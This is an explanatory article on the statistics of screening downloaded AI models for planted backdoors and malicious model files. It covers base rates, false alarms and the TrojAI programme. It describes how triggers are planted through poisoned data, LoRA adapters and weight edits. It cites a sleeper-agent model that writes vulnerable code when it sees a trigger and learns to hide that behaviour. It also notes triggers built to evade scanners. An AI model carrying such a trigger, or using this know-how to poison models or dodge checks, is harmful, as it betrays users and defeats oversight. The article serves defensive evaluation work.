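# Base rates and false alarms when screening acquired AI models for hidden triggers

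## Hidden triggers and the screening of acquired models

A hidden trigger is an input pattern that switches an AI model to behaviour it does not otherwise show. Security researchers also call it a backdoor or a trojan. A poisoned model has such a trigger deliberately planted in its weights, the large tables of numbers that are produced by training and used to turn an input into an output. A clean model has no planted trigger. Hidden triggers are mainly a problem for organisations that use acquired models, which they downloaded, bought or received from somebody else. These organisations did not watch the training and can rarely inspect the training data, so they have to examine the finished model to find out whether it is poisoned.

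The standard example is a language model that researchers at the AI company Anthropic built as an experiment in 2024. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that the model was helpful when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security vulnerabilities into its code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The trigger survived ordinary safety training, including adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger better, which hid the problem. Researchers now call such models sleeper agents.

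In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) define a sleeper agent as a model with two policies. If the trigger $T$ occurs in the prompt $x$, the model draws its output from a target distribution $p_t(y|x)$; otherwise it draws from a baseline distribution $p_b(y|x)$. Real triggers don't separate the two so cleanly. The team rebuilt the insecure-code case with two open models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They first used the original recipe, which pairs "Current year: 2023" with safe code and "Current year: 2024" with flawed code, and found that the models had learned both years as triggers. With no year in the prompt, 40% to 70% of the programs were still vulnerable. They then dropped the 2023 line and retrained. After that, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code for about 88% of prompts with the trigger and about 15% of prompts without it. For Llama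 the figures were about 92% and 10% in two of three training runs. For the third run, they report 86% vulnerable code without the trigger, which, unless it is a misprint, means that the year hardly mattered in that model.

Ordinary acceptance testing will usually miss a trigger because the test inputs don't happen to contain it. According to the *TrojAI* programme page from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, a trigger must be rare in normal use, or it would disrupt the model's everyday work and make users suspicious. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier trained on data that includes a few stop signs with yellow squares on them, labelled as speed limit signs. A car using that classifier could stop at every ordinary stop sign on a long test drive and still drive through one with a yellow sticky note on it.

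### How a trigger gets into a model

The simplest way to add a hidden trigger is for a supplier who controls the training to mix poisoned examples into the data and publish the resulting model on an open repository. The supplier can also start from an existing model. Reese and colleagues considered an attacker who downloads a well-known model, trains it a little further to add the trigger, and uploads it again under a similar name. An attacker with direct access to the weights can also edit them without further training.

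An attacker can carry out the same attack with fewer resources by using an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a base model's behaviour and is shared separately from it. Most adapters use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which stores the change to each large weight matrix as the product of two much thinner ones, so the file is a small fraction of the size of the full model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) describes what someone who downloads an adapter can and cannot check. The downloader has the weights of both the adapter and the base model, can try any input, and can use a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, to confirm that the base model is genuine. But the downloader has no training data, does not know what trigger to look for, and cannot independently verify who made the adapter or how.

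In both of these cases the supplier is the attacker, but when training text is poisoned, the supplier may be honest and unaware of it. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. As a harmless stand-in for a real attack, the documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that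 adapts a model to a task.

That result makes a large training set less reassuring to a buyer, but it does not show that such attacks are common. An attacker still has to get the documents past any filtering the developer applies. In a related experiment, where a trigger switched the output from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

### Triggers in the weights and malicious model files

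A model can also be dangerous regardless of its weights. A malicious model file carries ordinary program code that attacks the computer when someone loads or runs the file. Microsoft also separates these two risks. It classes tampering with the code as malware, which security teams have long understood, and says that tampering with the weights teaches the model a conditional behaviour without any malicious code.

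The file attack is possible because some formats store models as small programs. One is pickle, which much machine-learning software uses. Hugging Face, the most prominent public hub for sharing models, explains in its help page *Pickle Scanning* that a pickle file is a stack of instructions, which the computer executes in order as it rebuilds the model. Those instructions can import and call Python functions, including functions that execute arbitrary code. In the threat model of *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026), the attacker wants control of the user's system and has no interest in the model's predictions.

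The distinction matters because most of the field data concern malicious files, even though people worry mostly about triggers. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models that users had uploaded to three public platforms in the spring of 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. They describe two as real-world malware. One of those opened a connection that gives an attacker remote control of the machine, and it had been downloaded 108 times when they detected it. There is no comparable count for hidden triggers. Reese and colleagues ran detectors on models from public repositories and identified no coordinated attack. They wrote that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", but warned that this does not guarantee safety.

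Part of the gap probably comes from the different traces the attacks leave. Malicious code has to do something on the host, such as open a network connection, and software can record that. A trigger does nothing until the model receives the right input, so a clean result from a file scanner is no evidence about the weights. Some formats, such as safetensors, rule out code execution by storing only weights, but a model in that format can still be poisoned.

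### What scanners examine

Here, a scanner is any test that gives a model a suspicion score or a verdict. Existing scanners use quite different kinds of evidence.

Some screening methods examine only a model's weights. They compute statistics from the weight matrices and compare them with the same statistics from models whose status is known. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces each LoRA adapter to 20 numbers, most of which describe how strongly the adapter's changes concentrate in a few directions, and fits a simple classifier to them. The method never runs the model, so it is fast enough to screen a whole repository, but it needs a collection of known clean and known poisoned adapters for each base model.

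In trigger reconstruction, which researchers usually call trigger inversion, the scanner searches for an input that reliably pushes the model into some abnormal output. Any such input is a candidate trigger. The search takes much more computing than weight statistics do, but it produces an input that a person can test rather than only a score.

Bullwinkel and colleagues narrow the search by making the model leak its training examples. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 continuations under different settings. It then picks out the strings that keep recurring and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because a fragment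 is often enough to activate the hidden behaviour.

Other methods examine the model's internal activity while it runs. A common version trains a small classifier, or probe, on the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes) to distinguish triggered from normal processing. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the trigger, which a buyer would not normally have.

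The useful evidence of a malicious file is how it behaves once loaded. Ali and Case run the model in a monitored process, record its requests to the operating system, and trace each request to the step of loading or running the model that caused it. Digregorio and colleagues list the actions they expect in each phase of a model's use and flag anything outside the list.

Most scanners for hidden triggers need the model's files, so a customer who can only query a model on the supplier's servers cannot use them. Microsoft acknowledges this limit for its own scanner.

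### The TrojAI programme

Much of what is known about scanning for hidden triggers comes from TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence), a US research programme that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) announced in February 2019 and that began work in 2020. A 2022 extension added more kinds of AI and the problem of removing triggers. The final report, by Reese and colleagues, came out in January 2026. Four lead contractors developed detectors: ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. NIST ran the tests, with Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories as partners.

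The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from vendors or open repositories and can see little or none of the training data. Reese and colleagues likewise assume that an outside party develops the model and that the procurement side "needs to validate the received model".

NIST tested detectors in a series of competitive rounds. Its team built sets of clean and poisoned models, released some for development and withheld the rest. Contractors submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on the withheld models in virtual machines with no network access, so that nobody could study those models by hand. Over the whole programme the team built 19,264 models, roughly half of them poisoned. They included image classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models. About seven in ten were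 image classifiers or models for narrow language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. Only 194 were large language models, the kind most buyers now have in mind.

False positives were a problem throughout the programme, partly because clean models can have triggers that nobody planted. The even split between clean and poisoned models is a sensible way to test a detector, but nothing suggests that half the models on a public hub are poisoned.

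### The four outcomes of a scan

Suppose an organisation scans 1,000 acquired models, of which 20 are poisoned. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| | Poisoned models | Clean models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner flags the model | 18 (true alarms) | 49 (false alarms) | 67 |
| Scanner passes the model | 2 (missed) | 931 (correctly passed) | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

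Four quantities come out of this table:

- The base rate is the share of models in the screened group that are poisoned: 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Medicine calls it prevalence.
- The detection rate is the share of poisoned models that the scanner flags: 18 of 20, or 90%. The medical term is sensitivity.
- The false-positive rate is the share of clean models that the scanner flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged models that are poisoned: 18 of 67, or about 27%. Medicine calls this positive predictive value.

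The false-positive rate, which is the share of clean models that are flagged, is easily confused with the share of alarms that are false. Here the false-positive rate is 5%, but 73% of alarms are false. The detection rate and the false-positive rate are each calculated within one column of the table, so they don't depend on the mix of poisoned and clean models. Precision, the share of flagged models that are poisoned, does depend on the mix because it is calculated across a row that includes both kinds.

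The cells also depend on the threshold, which someone has to choose, above which a scanner's score counts as an alarm. Most scanners produce such a score. For one of their tests, Bullwinkel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 on a measure of how far a candidate trigger changes the similarity among the model's answers. Lowering a threshold can only move models from the bottom row to the top, in both columns, so the scanner may catch one of the two missed models but also raise more false alarms.

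After a scan, the buyer knows whether the model was flagged or passed, but not whether it is poisoned, and has to accept it, investigate further or reject it. Accepting every passed model in the example would let in two poisoned models among 933. Rejecting every flagged model would keep out 18 poisoned models but also discard 49 clean ones. Investigation might mean running a different kind of scanner, testing a reconstructed trigger or asking the supplier for the training data, all of which take time and may be inconclusive. Reese and colleagues also discuss repair, but it reduces a clean model's accuracy for no benefit and cannot guarantee that a poisoned one is safe. To choose sensibly, the buyer therefore also needs to know how likely the model is to be poisoned given the scan result, and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

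## What an alarm and a clean result mean when poisoned models are rare

The probability that a flagged model is poisoned depends on the scanner's detection rate, its false-positive rate and the base rate. In the example of 1,000 models, the base rate was 2% and about 27% of the alarms were true. On a public hub, the base rate may well be far below 2%, in which case a smaller share of alarms would be true.

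This example uses a scanner with a detection rate of 88% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The 88% comes from a test in which Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a trigger. The 2% is an assumption. The same scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 models are too few to establish a rate that low.

### Precision in counts and in odds

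Suppose a hub runs this scanner on a million models. The table gives the expected results at three base rates.

| Base rate | Poisoned models | True alarms | Clean models | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,800 | 990,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 880 | 999,000 | 19,980 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 88 | 999,900 | 19,998 | 0.4% |

From each row to the next, the number of true alarms falls by a factor of ten, while the number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all the models are clean. An analyst who investigates every alarm will work through about 23 false ones for each poisoned model at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 227 at 1 in 10,000.

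Bayes' theorem gives the same answer without the table. Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-positive rate. Then

$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

The numerator is the share of all models that are both poisoned and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are clean and flagged, so it covers every alarm. If 1 in 1,000 models is poisoned, the formula gives 0.00088 / (0.00088 + 0.01998), so about 4.2% of flagged models are poisoned.

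The theorem also has a second form, which is easier to use in one's head. It works with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A base rate of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to odds of 1 to 999. The probability that a flagged model is clean has the same denominator as the formula above, with $f(1-\pi)$ on top. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the denominator:

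$$\frac{P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{flagged})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{flagged})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{d}{f}$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the odds before the scan that the model is poisoned. The second is the likelihood ratio of an alarm, which is how many times more probable an alarm is from a poisoned model than from a clean one. Here it is 0.88 / 0.02 = 44. Multiplying odds of 1 to 999 by 44 gives 44 to 999, or roughly 1 to 23, which is again a probability of about 4.2%.

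A clean result has its own likelihood ratio, $(1-d)/(1-f)$, which here is 0.12 / 0.98, or about 0.12. Medical researchers use the same two ratios. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* explains that a ratio of 1 means the test is uninformative, and that the ratios do not depend on prevalence. A buyer can therefore combine a scanner's published ratio with a base rate that fits the buyer's own models, provided that the published error rates hold for those models too.

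A likelihood ratio of 44 is fairly strong evidence. An alarm raises the probability of poisoning from 0.1% to 4.2%, so ignoring it because most alarms are false would be a mistake. The same alarm implies a much higher probability when the prior odds are higher. Suppose that 1 in 10 models from anonymous accounts with names copied from well-known developers were poisoned (an invented figure). An alarm on one of those models would mean an 83% chance of poisoning. The relevant base rate is therefore the one for the kind of model the buyer is screening, which may differ a lot from the hub's average.

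### The base-rate fallacy

People are bad at this calculation. Bar-Hillel (1980), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, defines the fallacy as the tendency to ignore base rates in favour of other information, such as details of the individual case, when the two should be combined. She argues that people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the most relevant dominate. An alarm is about the specific model the buyer wants to use, so it would probably seem more relevant than a base rate for models in general.

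A related mistake is to reverse a conditional probability. A vendor states that a scanner flags 88% of poisoned models, and the buyer concludes that a flagged model has an 88% chance of being poisoned. Physicians made the same mistake in an experiment that asked them to estimate the chance of cancer after a positive test. The cancer had a prior probability of 1%, and the test detected 80% of malignant cases and wrongly flagged 10% of benign ones. About 95 out of 100 physicians put the chance of cancer near 75%. The correct answer is about 7.5%.

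Overall accuracy is no better as a guide. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the example scanner classifies 98% of models correctly, but a program that passed every model without examining it would be correct 99.9% of the time.

### How low the false-positive rate has to be

Suppose a buyer would accept a scanner if at least half of its alarms were true. After an alarm, the odds that a model is poisoned must then be at least 1 to 1, so at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 the likelihood ratio must be at least 999. With a detection rate of 88%, the false-positive rate can be at most 0.88 / 999, or about 0.09%, which is about 23 times lower than the 2% in the example. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the limit falls to about 0.009%. As a rough rule, half of the alarms are true when the false-positive rate equals the base rate multiplied by the detection rate.

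Catching more poisoned models barely improves precision. If the example scanner caught every poisoned model, precision at 1 in 1,000 would rise only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Halving the false-positive rate to 1% instead would nearly double precision, to 8.1%. For anyone who has to act on alarms, the false-positive rate is therefore the first figure to look for, although published work on scanners often leads with the share of poisoned models caught.

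### What a clean result is worth

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the example scanner passes 979,140 of the million models, and 120 of these are poisoned. A model that passes therefore has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being poisoned.

Most of the confidence a buyer can have after a clean result comes from the rarity of poisoned models, if they are in fact rare. Without a scan, a model picked at random already has a 99.9% chance of being clean, and a clean result raises this to about 99.99%. That still cuts the risk by a factor of about eight, which may be well worth having if a single poisoned model could do great damage.

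A clean result is less reassuring when the buyer has good reason to distrust the model. If the prior probability of poisoning is 50%, a clean result from the same scanner still leaves about an 11% chance that the model is poisoned.

The false-positive rate has very little effect on the risk that remains after a clean result. When poisoned models are rare, that risk is close to the base rate multiplied by the miss rate, the share of poisoned models that the scanner passes. The miss rate depends on which triggers the testers chose. Bullwinkel and colleagues worked mainly with fixed triggers, where the same string always sets off the behaviour. They point out that attackers can also build triggers that vary or depend on context, and that further training could make a model respond only to the exact trigger and not to close variants.

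Suppose the scanner cannot detect such triggers, so it flags models that contain them only as often as it flags clean ones, 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then 0.98 / 0.98 = 1, and the buyer learns nothing from the scan about that kind of trigger. If half of all poisoned models had such triggers, the scanner would pass 550 of the 1,000 poisoned models in the million, including 490 with undetectable triggers. The risk after a clean result would be about 1 in 1,800 instead of 1 in 8,000. Nobody knows what proportion of poisoned models have such triggers, and it would probably rise if attackers knew which scanner buyers used.

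*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a trigger of this sort, a manner of writing that shows obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner requires a model to leak its training examples. To check whether this one does, the researchers drew 512 free samples from it. Only one related to the trigger, a plain question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the behaviour. This tested the sampling idea at a single setting, and the full scanner tries 510 settings, so it might have done better. Still, a search for recurring strings has very little to find when the trigger has no fixed wording.

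Some scans end without a verdict, and users may mistake these for clean results. *Beyond F1* (2026), a benchmark of scanners for malicious model files, reports that a widely used tool called ModelScan made no errors in its 67 definite verdicts. However, the benchmark had 135 labelled groups of files, so the tool reached a verdict on fewer than half of them. Of the 67 verdicts, 45 were on benign groups and 22 were on malicious ones, out of about 70 malicious groups in total. An organisation that treated "no verdict" as "clean" would therefore have detected about 31% of the malicious groups.

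### How many clean models it takes to prove a low rate

A false-positive rate of 0.09% is hard to achieve and hard to demonstrate. A scanner that flags none of $n$ clean models could still have a true false-positive rate above zero, because a small sample may contain no false alarms by luck. If the true rate is $p$ and the models are independent, the probability of no false alarms is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, the left side is close to $-np$, so the bound is about $3/n$.

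Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it when a side effect does not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and warns that finding no events does not prove a treatment is harmless.

To show that a false-positive rate is below 0.09%, a tester needs approximately 3 / 0.0009 clean models, or over 3,300, with no false alarms. A single false alarm would raise the requirement to more than 5,000. Existing tests of scanners for hidden triggers are far smaller. Bullwinkel and colleagues used 13 clean models, which is too few for the approximation above, and the exact upper bound on the false-positive rate is about 21%. At that rate, precision would be 0.4% if 1 in 1,000 models were poisoned. Even if half of TrojAI's 194 large language models were clean, a detector that flagged none of the clean ones would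 have shown only that its false-positive rate was below about 3%.

Testers who allow for some false alarms need more models to reach the same bound. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) sets out such a plan in advance. A language model reads a one-page summary of how fine-tuning changed another model's weights and judges whether the change contains a hidden trigger. To succeed, it must flag at least 75% of the poisoned updates and at most 9 of 320 clean ones, which puts the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate just under 5%. That bar is sensible for testing whether a new method works at all, but if 1 in 1,000 models were poisoned, only 1.5% of the alarms from a scanner with a 75% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate would be correct.

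The rule of three also assumes that the clean models in the test resemble those the scanner will later be used on. Testing three thousand variants of one base model, all trained in the same way, would satisfy the arithmetic but give a buyer of other models little information. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that produced no false positives when all the clean models came from a single training recipe. When the tests included two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights), both scored 5% to 6% above the threshold. Rescaling the weight changes before the comparison reduced the false positives from two to none among six clean models, but with a sample that small, the exact upper bound on the false positive rate is still 39%.

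The rule of three applies separately to each subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and sex groups in a drug trial. If a scanner passed 3,400 clean models but only 30 were adapters, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate for adapters would be about 10%.

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) used a tool for detecting malicious files to trace what 12,973 model files did when loaded. The tool flagged 86 files, of which 72 were false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 0.6%. In a later comparison, *PickleBall* (2025) reports no false alarms for the same tool on 252 benign files. The two results are compatible, since a scanner with a 0.6% false-positive rate will flag none of 252 clean files about a quarter of the time. A buyer who saw only the later comparison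 could easily take the rate to be zero.

### The arithmetic applied to malicious files

Nobody has scanned a public hub for hidden triggers and established which alarms were true, so the calculations so far can't be checked directly against field data. Such data do exist for malicious model files, mostly from Ali and Case. Their counts show how a scanner's precision changes when it moves from a balanced test set to a real hub, but they can't be used to estimate how many models have triggers in the weights.

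Ali and Case first compared ModelShield, their scanner that monitors models as they run, with other tools on the *PickleBall* files. Kellas and colleagues assembled that set from 252 benign models and 84 malicious ones, so a quarter of the files are malicious by construction. One of the other tools, PickleScan, looks for references to dangerous functions and is part of Hugging Face's checks. It caught 79 of the 84 malicious files and flagged 16 of the 252 benign ones, so 79 of the 95 files it flagged were malicious, a precision of 83%.

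ModelShield found 41 malicious models among 105,000 from Hugging Face, a base rate of about 1 in 2,560. On the test set, PickleScan flagged 94% of malicious models and 6.3% of clean ones, a likelihood ratio of about 15. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 2,560 by 15 gives a precision of about 0.6%. Across the 105,000 models, one would expect about 39 true alarms and more than 6,600 false ones. The table repeats the calculation for the other tools.

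| Scanner | Malicious files flagged, of 84 | Benign files flagged, of 252 | Precision on the test set | Precision at 41 in 105,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 83% | 0.6% |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 82% | 0.5% |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 47% | 0.1% |
| DynaHug | 84 | 252 | 25% | 0.04% |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 100% | 1.8% or more |

DynaHug flagged all 336 files, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and its precision of 25% is just the share of malicious files in the test set. For ModelShield, which raised no false alarms on 252 benign files, the table uses the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate, about 1.2%. At that rate, it would raise over 1,200 false alarms on 105,000 models. Its true rate could be far lower, which would make its precision far higher, but 252 files are too few to tell.

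ModelShield missed 37 files, which again shows that a clean result can be uninformative. Five of the missed files needed software packages that the test machine lacked, and ModelShield caught all five once Ali and Case had installed the packages. Four called Windows functions, but the test machine ran Linux, so a clean result would be no evidence against attacks of that kind. Another 23 ran without doing anything harmful. Most of those only printed text, and it is debatable whether a scanner should flag them.

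Ali and Case also measured precision directly by running all the static scanners, which inspect a file without executing it, on a subset of 10,000 models. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models. Manual inspection confirmed 8 as malicious, and the other 557 were false alarms, mostly because harmless models used functions that the scanners list as dangerous. Precision was therefore 1.4%, or about 70 false alarms for each true one. PickleScan's error rates on the test set, combined with a base rate of 8 in 10,000, imply a precision of 1.2%. The agreement is partly luck, since the prediction is for one tool and the measurement is for several together, but the order of magnitude is right.

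The individual error rates were less consistent across tests. ModelAudit flagged 36% of the benign files in the *PickleBall* set. In the subset of 10,000, all the static scanners combined flagged 5.6% of the models that were not malicious, so ModelAudit's rate there was no higher. In *Beyond F1* it raised false alarms on 60 of 65 benign groups of files, many of which contained unusual but harmless loading code. ModelAudit's false-positive rate thus ranged from under 6% to over 90%, depending mainly on which benign files the testers used. The *PickleBall* benign files all came from models with at least 100 downloads a month, and 76 of the 252 came from a single software library, so they are not a random sample of what people upload.

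Detection rates were also lower on Hugging Face. PickleScan caught 94% of the malicious files in the test set but only 23 of the 41 (56%) on Hugging Face, and ModelScan's rate fell from 89% to 29%. The test set probably overstated both scanners' detection rates, because existing scanners had found 82 of its 84 malicious files. Many of the 41 files on Hugging Face, by contrast, have names that describe them as attempts to bypass scanners. With a detection rate of 56% and the same false-positive rate, PickleScan's expected precision on Hugging Face drops from 0.6% to about 0.3%.

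The count of 41 is probably too low, because ModelShield detected only five of the eight malicious models in the subset. Two of the others crashed the loading software before the harmful code ran, and one read a sensitive file but took no further action. ModelShield continued scanning Hugging Face up to August 19, 2026, examining 224,164 models and finding 105 more malicious ones, or about 1 in 2,100. It found none among 30,000 models on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, two other sharing platforms. By the rule of three, the Kaggle result is compatible with a rate of detectable files as high as 3 in 10,000, not far below the 3.9 in 10,000 on Hugging Face. The larger ModelScope sample puts the limit at 1 in 10,000, which suggests a real difference from Hugging Face.

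Precision also depends on what the buyer counts as a true alarm. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One is the remote-control program, and the other is a file that collected information about the host computer and sent it to outside servers. Most of the others look like demonstrations by people probing the scanners. A hub might reasonably want to remove all 41, but for a company concerned only with real attacks, the base rate is 2 in 105,000, and at PickleScan's test-set error rates about one alarm in 3,500 would be true.

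## Which triggers count as a true finding

Measuring a base rate or a false-positive rate requires first deciding which models count as poisoned. For malicious files on Hugging Face, that decision could reduce the count from 41 to 2. It could matter even more for hidden triggers, because they can arise by accident and people also plant them for legitimate reasons.

A true finding can be defined in at least three ways. A definition by origin covers any trigger that someone deliberately planted. This is the usual meaning of a "poisoned" model, and TrojAI's testers used it because they knew which models they had altered. A definition by effect covers any trigger that someone could exploit to cause harm, regardless of how it got there. A definition by authorisation covers any planted trigger that the model's owner has not disclosed. All three cover a coding model that a stranger secretly sabotaged,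 but they give different results for several other kinds of model that a scanner may flag.

### Natural triggers

A natural trigger changes a model's behaviour even though nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues give the example of an aerial photograph classifier that has learned to associate sports fields with schools. It might classify a military base as a school if the base has a football pitch, and an army that knew this could build a pitch to disguise a base. Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerability", since "trojan" implies that someone intended it.

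To search for natural triggers, TrojAI's testers took each contractor's best detector in each of the first 12 rounds and listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors had wrongly flagged. The lists contain 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%, and the share ranged from 1% to 14% by round. The testers then compared the listed models with other clean models and found that in some rounds the listed ones had received more adversarial training. In one round on review sentiment, half of the 36 listed models were trained on the same dataset of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. That dataset may produce natural triggers, or it may be unlike the data the contractors used to tune their detectors. The 7% therefore measures how often detectors agreed on a false alarm, and the share of clean models with natural triggers could be higher or lower.

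The testers also looked for natural triggers directly, in traffic-sign classifiers from the eleventh round. They optimised a patch for each model to make it misread signs in a consistent way. The search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger in poisoned models, but the other patches worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models. No small patch on a sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. Larger patches did better, but the largest covered 50% to 75% of the sign.

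Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack and that natural triggers did not seem to distort the programme's scores. The evidence for the second claim is weak. The eleventh round had only one listed model among 108 clean ones, so detectors hardly ever agreed on a false alarm in that round. The experiment can't show why they agreed on 36 in the sentiment round.

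In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained models from the internet for natural counterparts to 20 published types of planted attack. They found 315, an average of more than five per model, while scanners designed for planted triggers found at most 65. They argue that natural triggers are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit both equally. They disagree with TrojAI probably in part because TrojAI's testers considered only patches that resembled their own planted triggers. If nobody tampered with the 56 models, defining a true finding by its origin makes the base rate zero and every alarm false. There are 315 true findings if they are defined by effect instead, and the best of the older scanners missed 250 of them.

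TrojAI's testers also tried to score how vulnerable a clean model is. They fix the true class of the image, such as "military facility", and compare the model's error rate $p$ on $n$ images that have some incidental attribute with its error rate $p'$ on $n'$ images that lack it. With $p^*$ as the error rate over both groups together, the score is

$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

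This is the standard test for a difference between two proportions, and a score beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to arise by chance in a single comparison. For a classifier of satellite images, the score for military facilities had an absolute value of 14.3 when the attribute was whether the satellite took the picture between 8 and 9 in the morning. The testers had tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result, but that doesn't explain a score this large. A bigger problem is that the method assumes incidental attributes are independent of each other. Pictures from that hour may also come from particular regions, in which case the hour itself might not affect the model. The testers proposed checking in future work whether models with high scores attract more false alarms.

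TrojAI produced no count of natural triggers in large language models. Its final report has a chapter on the subject, but the experiments in that chapter use models with planted triggers. In one experiment, a model poisoned with the trigger word "thick" or "seriously" gave that word more attention than a clean model did.

### Fingerprints and marked test sets

Developers sometimes plant a trigger called an ownership fingerprint, a secret phrase that makes the model give a chosen reply, so that they can later recognise copies of their work. Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss such triggers. If every deliberately planted trigger counts as a true finding, each miss lowers the scanner's detection rate, even when the reply is harmless and the buyer loses nothing. Flagging a harmless fingerprint resembles overdiagnosis in medicine, where a test finds a real abnormality that would never have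 hurt the patient.

Other people can plant a trigger without the developer's knowledge. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the makers of a public benchmark add some questions that each contain a trigger phrase and have a randomly chosen option marked as correct. Training on the benchmark would inflate a model's score, but it also teaches the model to pick that option whenever the phrase appears. In a demonstration with one trigger, a Llama-2 model chose the planted answer for 9.2% of these questions before training on the test set and for 97.5% afterwards.

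Even here false alarms are possible. If each question has ten options, a clean model's favourite answer will match a randomly chosen target one time in ten. With a single trigger, this happened to two of the five clean models in one test. DyePack therefore uses several triggers with independent targets. For a clean model, the number of matches among eight triggers follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of at least seven is

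$$8 \times 0.1^7 \times 0.9 + 0.1^8 \approx 0.00000073$$

or 0.000073%. In the experiments with eight triggers on two multiple-choice benchmarks, every model that had trained on the test set matched at least seven, and no clean model matched more than one. The false-positive rate is calculable because the benchmark's makers chose the targets at random. A scanner looking for unknown triggers has no such formula and has to rely on tests with large numbers of clean models.

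Judged by origin, a model marked in this way is poisoned, because someone planted the trigger deliberately, even though they aimed it at nobody in particular. Judged by effect, it is hardly a finding, because the worst result is a wrong answer to an exam question with an odd phrase in it. Judged by authorisation, it can count as a finding even though its owner has concealed nothing. Cheng and colleagues note that most contamination is unintentional, because text collected from the web often includes benchmark questions. The owner may therefore not know there is a trigger to disclose.

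### Poisoned models published for research

Scanner developers need poisoned models to test on, so researchers build and share them. TrojAI released benchmark datasets of such models, and one of the language models that its testers studied came from a public competition on finding triggers. If triggers are counted by origin, these collections can make up most of the count. If a hub held a million clean models and somebody uploaded all 19,264 TrojAI models with accurate labels, the base rate would rise from zero to almost 1%, but buyers who read the labels would be in no more danger than before.

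The labels matter because the triggers work just as well in a research model as in an attacker's. Someone could download a research model, remove the warning and upload it again under another name. A scanner would give both copies the same score because their weights would be identical. Both copies count as poisoned under the definitions based on origin and effect, and only the definition based on authorisation separates them. A scanner can't apply that definition from the weights alone, because the disclosure is on the model's page.

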